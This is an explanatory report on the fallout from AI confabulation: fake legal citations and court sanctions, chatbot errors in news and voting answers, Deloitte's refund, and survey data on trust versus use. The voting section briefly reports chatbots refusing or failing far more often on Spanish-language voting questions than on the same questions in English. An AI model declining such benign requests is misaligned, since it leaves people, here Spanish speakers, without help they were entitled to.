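Even lawyers who have seen their own errors sometimes repeat them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a lawyer's papers in a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, contained 23 fake citations, many filed after the lawyer knew of the problem. Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more. These examples are extreme, and the public record makes learning look rarer than it is because lawyers who start checking citations after one embarrassment don't appear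 in it again.

Some people who repeat an AI's mistake may not have chosen to consult an AI, so even a lawyer who avoids chatbots could cite a made-up case. In November 2026, a senior British prosecutor cited a case that did not exist. According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

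### Fines, rules and the cost of checking

Fines have not risen steadily since *Mata*. The lawyer in *LeTennier* paid $5,000 for the fake citations, the same amount as in *Mata*. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a judge wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse", but fined the lawyer only $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. The judge also granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they are right on the merits, though their credibility is "in tatters".

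Judges also disagree about whether to punish lawyers at all. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

A $5,000 fine gives a busy lawyer little financial reason to check citations. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes an hour, worth $300, and skipping the check brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fine. The fine then costs $5 on average, and it would have to exceed $300,000 to make checking worthwhile on its own. Reputation, professional discipline and the risk of losing the case probably matter more, though they matter less to someone without a legal career.

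Opponents and courts bear much of the burden. AFP quotes a New York judge's warning that such blunders waste their time and money. Kotchka, who had failed to check his false citations, had to repay what they had cost his sister.

One US state amended its court rules in 2026 so that filings must include verification that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This rule is better targeted than a ban on AI because it covers citation errors whatever tool produced them. Hicks notes that Berkeley's law school went further and barred AI for most coursework.

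People who switch to a specialist product still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still confabulated 17% to 33% of the time. Free tools now help with part of the checking. For example, Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, builds software that compares AI's work with real court records.

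### News answers and the broadcasters' reputation

In court, the opposing side looks for false citations, but someone who asks a chatbot about the news usually has nobody to point out a mistake. Public evidence of chatbots' mistakes about the news therefore comes from organised tests.

One of the largest studies is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The most frequent problem was sourcing (31% of answers), which includes giving no source, so the 20% of answers with significant inaccuracies is a closer measure of confabulation than the 45%.

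In one answer, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants.

The BBC had run an earlier round by itself. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, even though refusals also fell, from 3% of questions to 0.5%. The EBU pressed regulators to enforce existing laws and was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly (EBU, 2025).

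Companies have since replaced the assistants that the broadcasters' journalists assessed. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, newer assistants answered most ordinary questions about BBC reports correctly. But those questions were multiple-choice, whereas the journalists also judged sources, quotations and context.

The broadcasters may lose trust because of errors they did not make. In separate BBC research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained mistakes. Survey answers like these are weak evidence of what people will do, but they suggest that some would blame the source as well as the assistant, an effect that an experiment measuring only trust in the AI would not detect.

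### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, at least three organisations tested chatbots on questions about elections or voting:

| Test | Answers with problems | Answers that could mislead a voter |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, published in May | 36% had a factual error | not reported |
| ISD, September | 29% incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | 13.9% inaccurate or outdated | 5.9% |

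The figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), and Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). They get smaller over time, but this is not evidence that chatbots improved over the summer, because the tests used different questions and definitions. For example, Forum AI's figure covers answers about elections in general, while the October figures cover only answers about how to vote.

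In October, Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Not answering is better than giving a false deadline, but it leaves Spanish speakers with less help.

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) made these results widely known. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, while Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done some of their testing through its developer interface. The researchers replied that they had compared the developer interface with the ordinary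 website and found similar results.

OpenAI objected to a different part of the story, in which NPR had pushed chatbots to suggest candidates. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company had already arranged to show voting information from Democracy Works, an elections non-profit, when users asked about registration or polling places. Showing a maintained record seems better than a warning, because the model no longer has to produce the date itself.

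Researchers saw these errors, but most of the voters they could have harmed did not. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them would have found out only after missing the real deadline. None of the tests measured how many people acted on a wrong answer, or whether anyone stopped using chatbots afterwards.

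They also lacked a comparison with what voters would otherwise have used. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". Giving up a chatbot makes sense only if the alternative is more accurate or its errors are easier to notice.

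### Consultants and refunds

Deloitte's Australian firm agreed in October 2025 to refund the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the welfare system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited nonexistent research. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative AI model, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed.

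An outside reader caught the errors after both Deloitte and its client had accepted the report. The refund moved some of the cost back to Deloitte, but neither the refund nor the disclosure shows that its staff used AI less or checked its output more.

The publicity did not prevent similar errors elsewhere in the industry. In June 2026, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication by KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors, was full of AI confabulations. Hale also relays a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text, so it benefits from such warnings.

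### Trust and use in surveys

Public failures have not stopped AI use from growing. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer conference in September 2026. Stated trust is a different matter, at least among programmers, whom the website Stack Overflow surveys every year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | not given | 43% | 33% |

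Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 79% of developers used AI, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 33% trusted its accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% used AI without saying they trusted its accuracy.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* drew 30,903 responses, but its figure for AI use is not directly comparable with those from earlier surveys. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process" and now asks about AI tools or agents at work. The respondents are also not a random sample, because people who visit the site often are more likely to see the survey.

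Use of AI also exceeds trust in it outside programming. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study. About two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Two thirds of the employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI.

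For news, the pattern may be reversed. The EBU and BBC's report cites a survey of 48 countries in which 7% of people got news from AI assistants every week. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Programmers often discover a wrong answer when their code fails, but readers of news summaries rarely learn of an error. This difference fits the experiments in which people lost trust only when they received feedback, although the surveys asked different questions of different populations.

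### Why people use what they distrust

General trust in AI, and reliance on it for the riskiest tasks, can fall while the share of users keeps rising, partly because of how surveys count use. A programmer who stops asking AI to design a system but still lets it write routine tests counts as a user both before and after. The Decoder reports that developers still turn to other people for important matters. Relying on AI less for risky tasks would be a sensible response to errors, and close to the task-by-task trust that Lee and See recommend.

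Convenience can also outweigh distrust. The lawyers in *Mata* used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. People without a lawyer often have no affordable alternative. For them, an assistant that is right most of the time may be better than nothing, provided they can check the parts a court will check.

Some people have little choice about using AI at work. AI use among summer associates rose from 80% to 96% during a period of constant news about fake citations. The survey figures don't show why, but students hoping for a permanent job have good reason to work the way their employer does, and they can use the tool every day even if they distrust it.

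People also easily discount errors that happen to strangers, sometimes with reason. A lawyer who reads about *Mata* does not learn how many other lawyers used ChatGPT without such a failure, and so cannot estimate from the case how often it would fail in their own work. A lawyer who already checks citations may rightly conclude that the case does not apply to them.

Developers' trust fell from 43% to 33% between two yearly surveys, but different people answered each one. Developers may have lost trust after seeing errors, or the fall may partly reflect more sceptical people answering the second survey. To measure how much each explanation matters, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after a failure and record both what they say and what they do. The lawyers in Charlotin's database would be a good group to start with, because the courts recorded when they caught each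 error and many of the lawyers' earlier and later filings are public.
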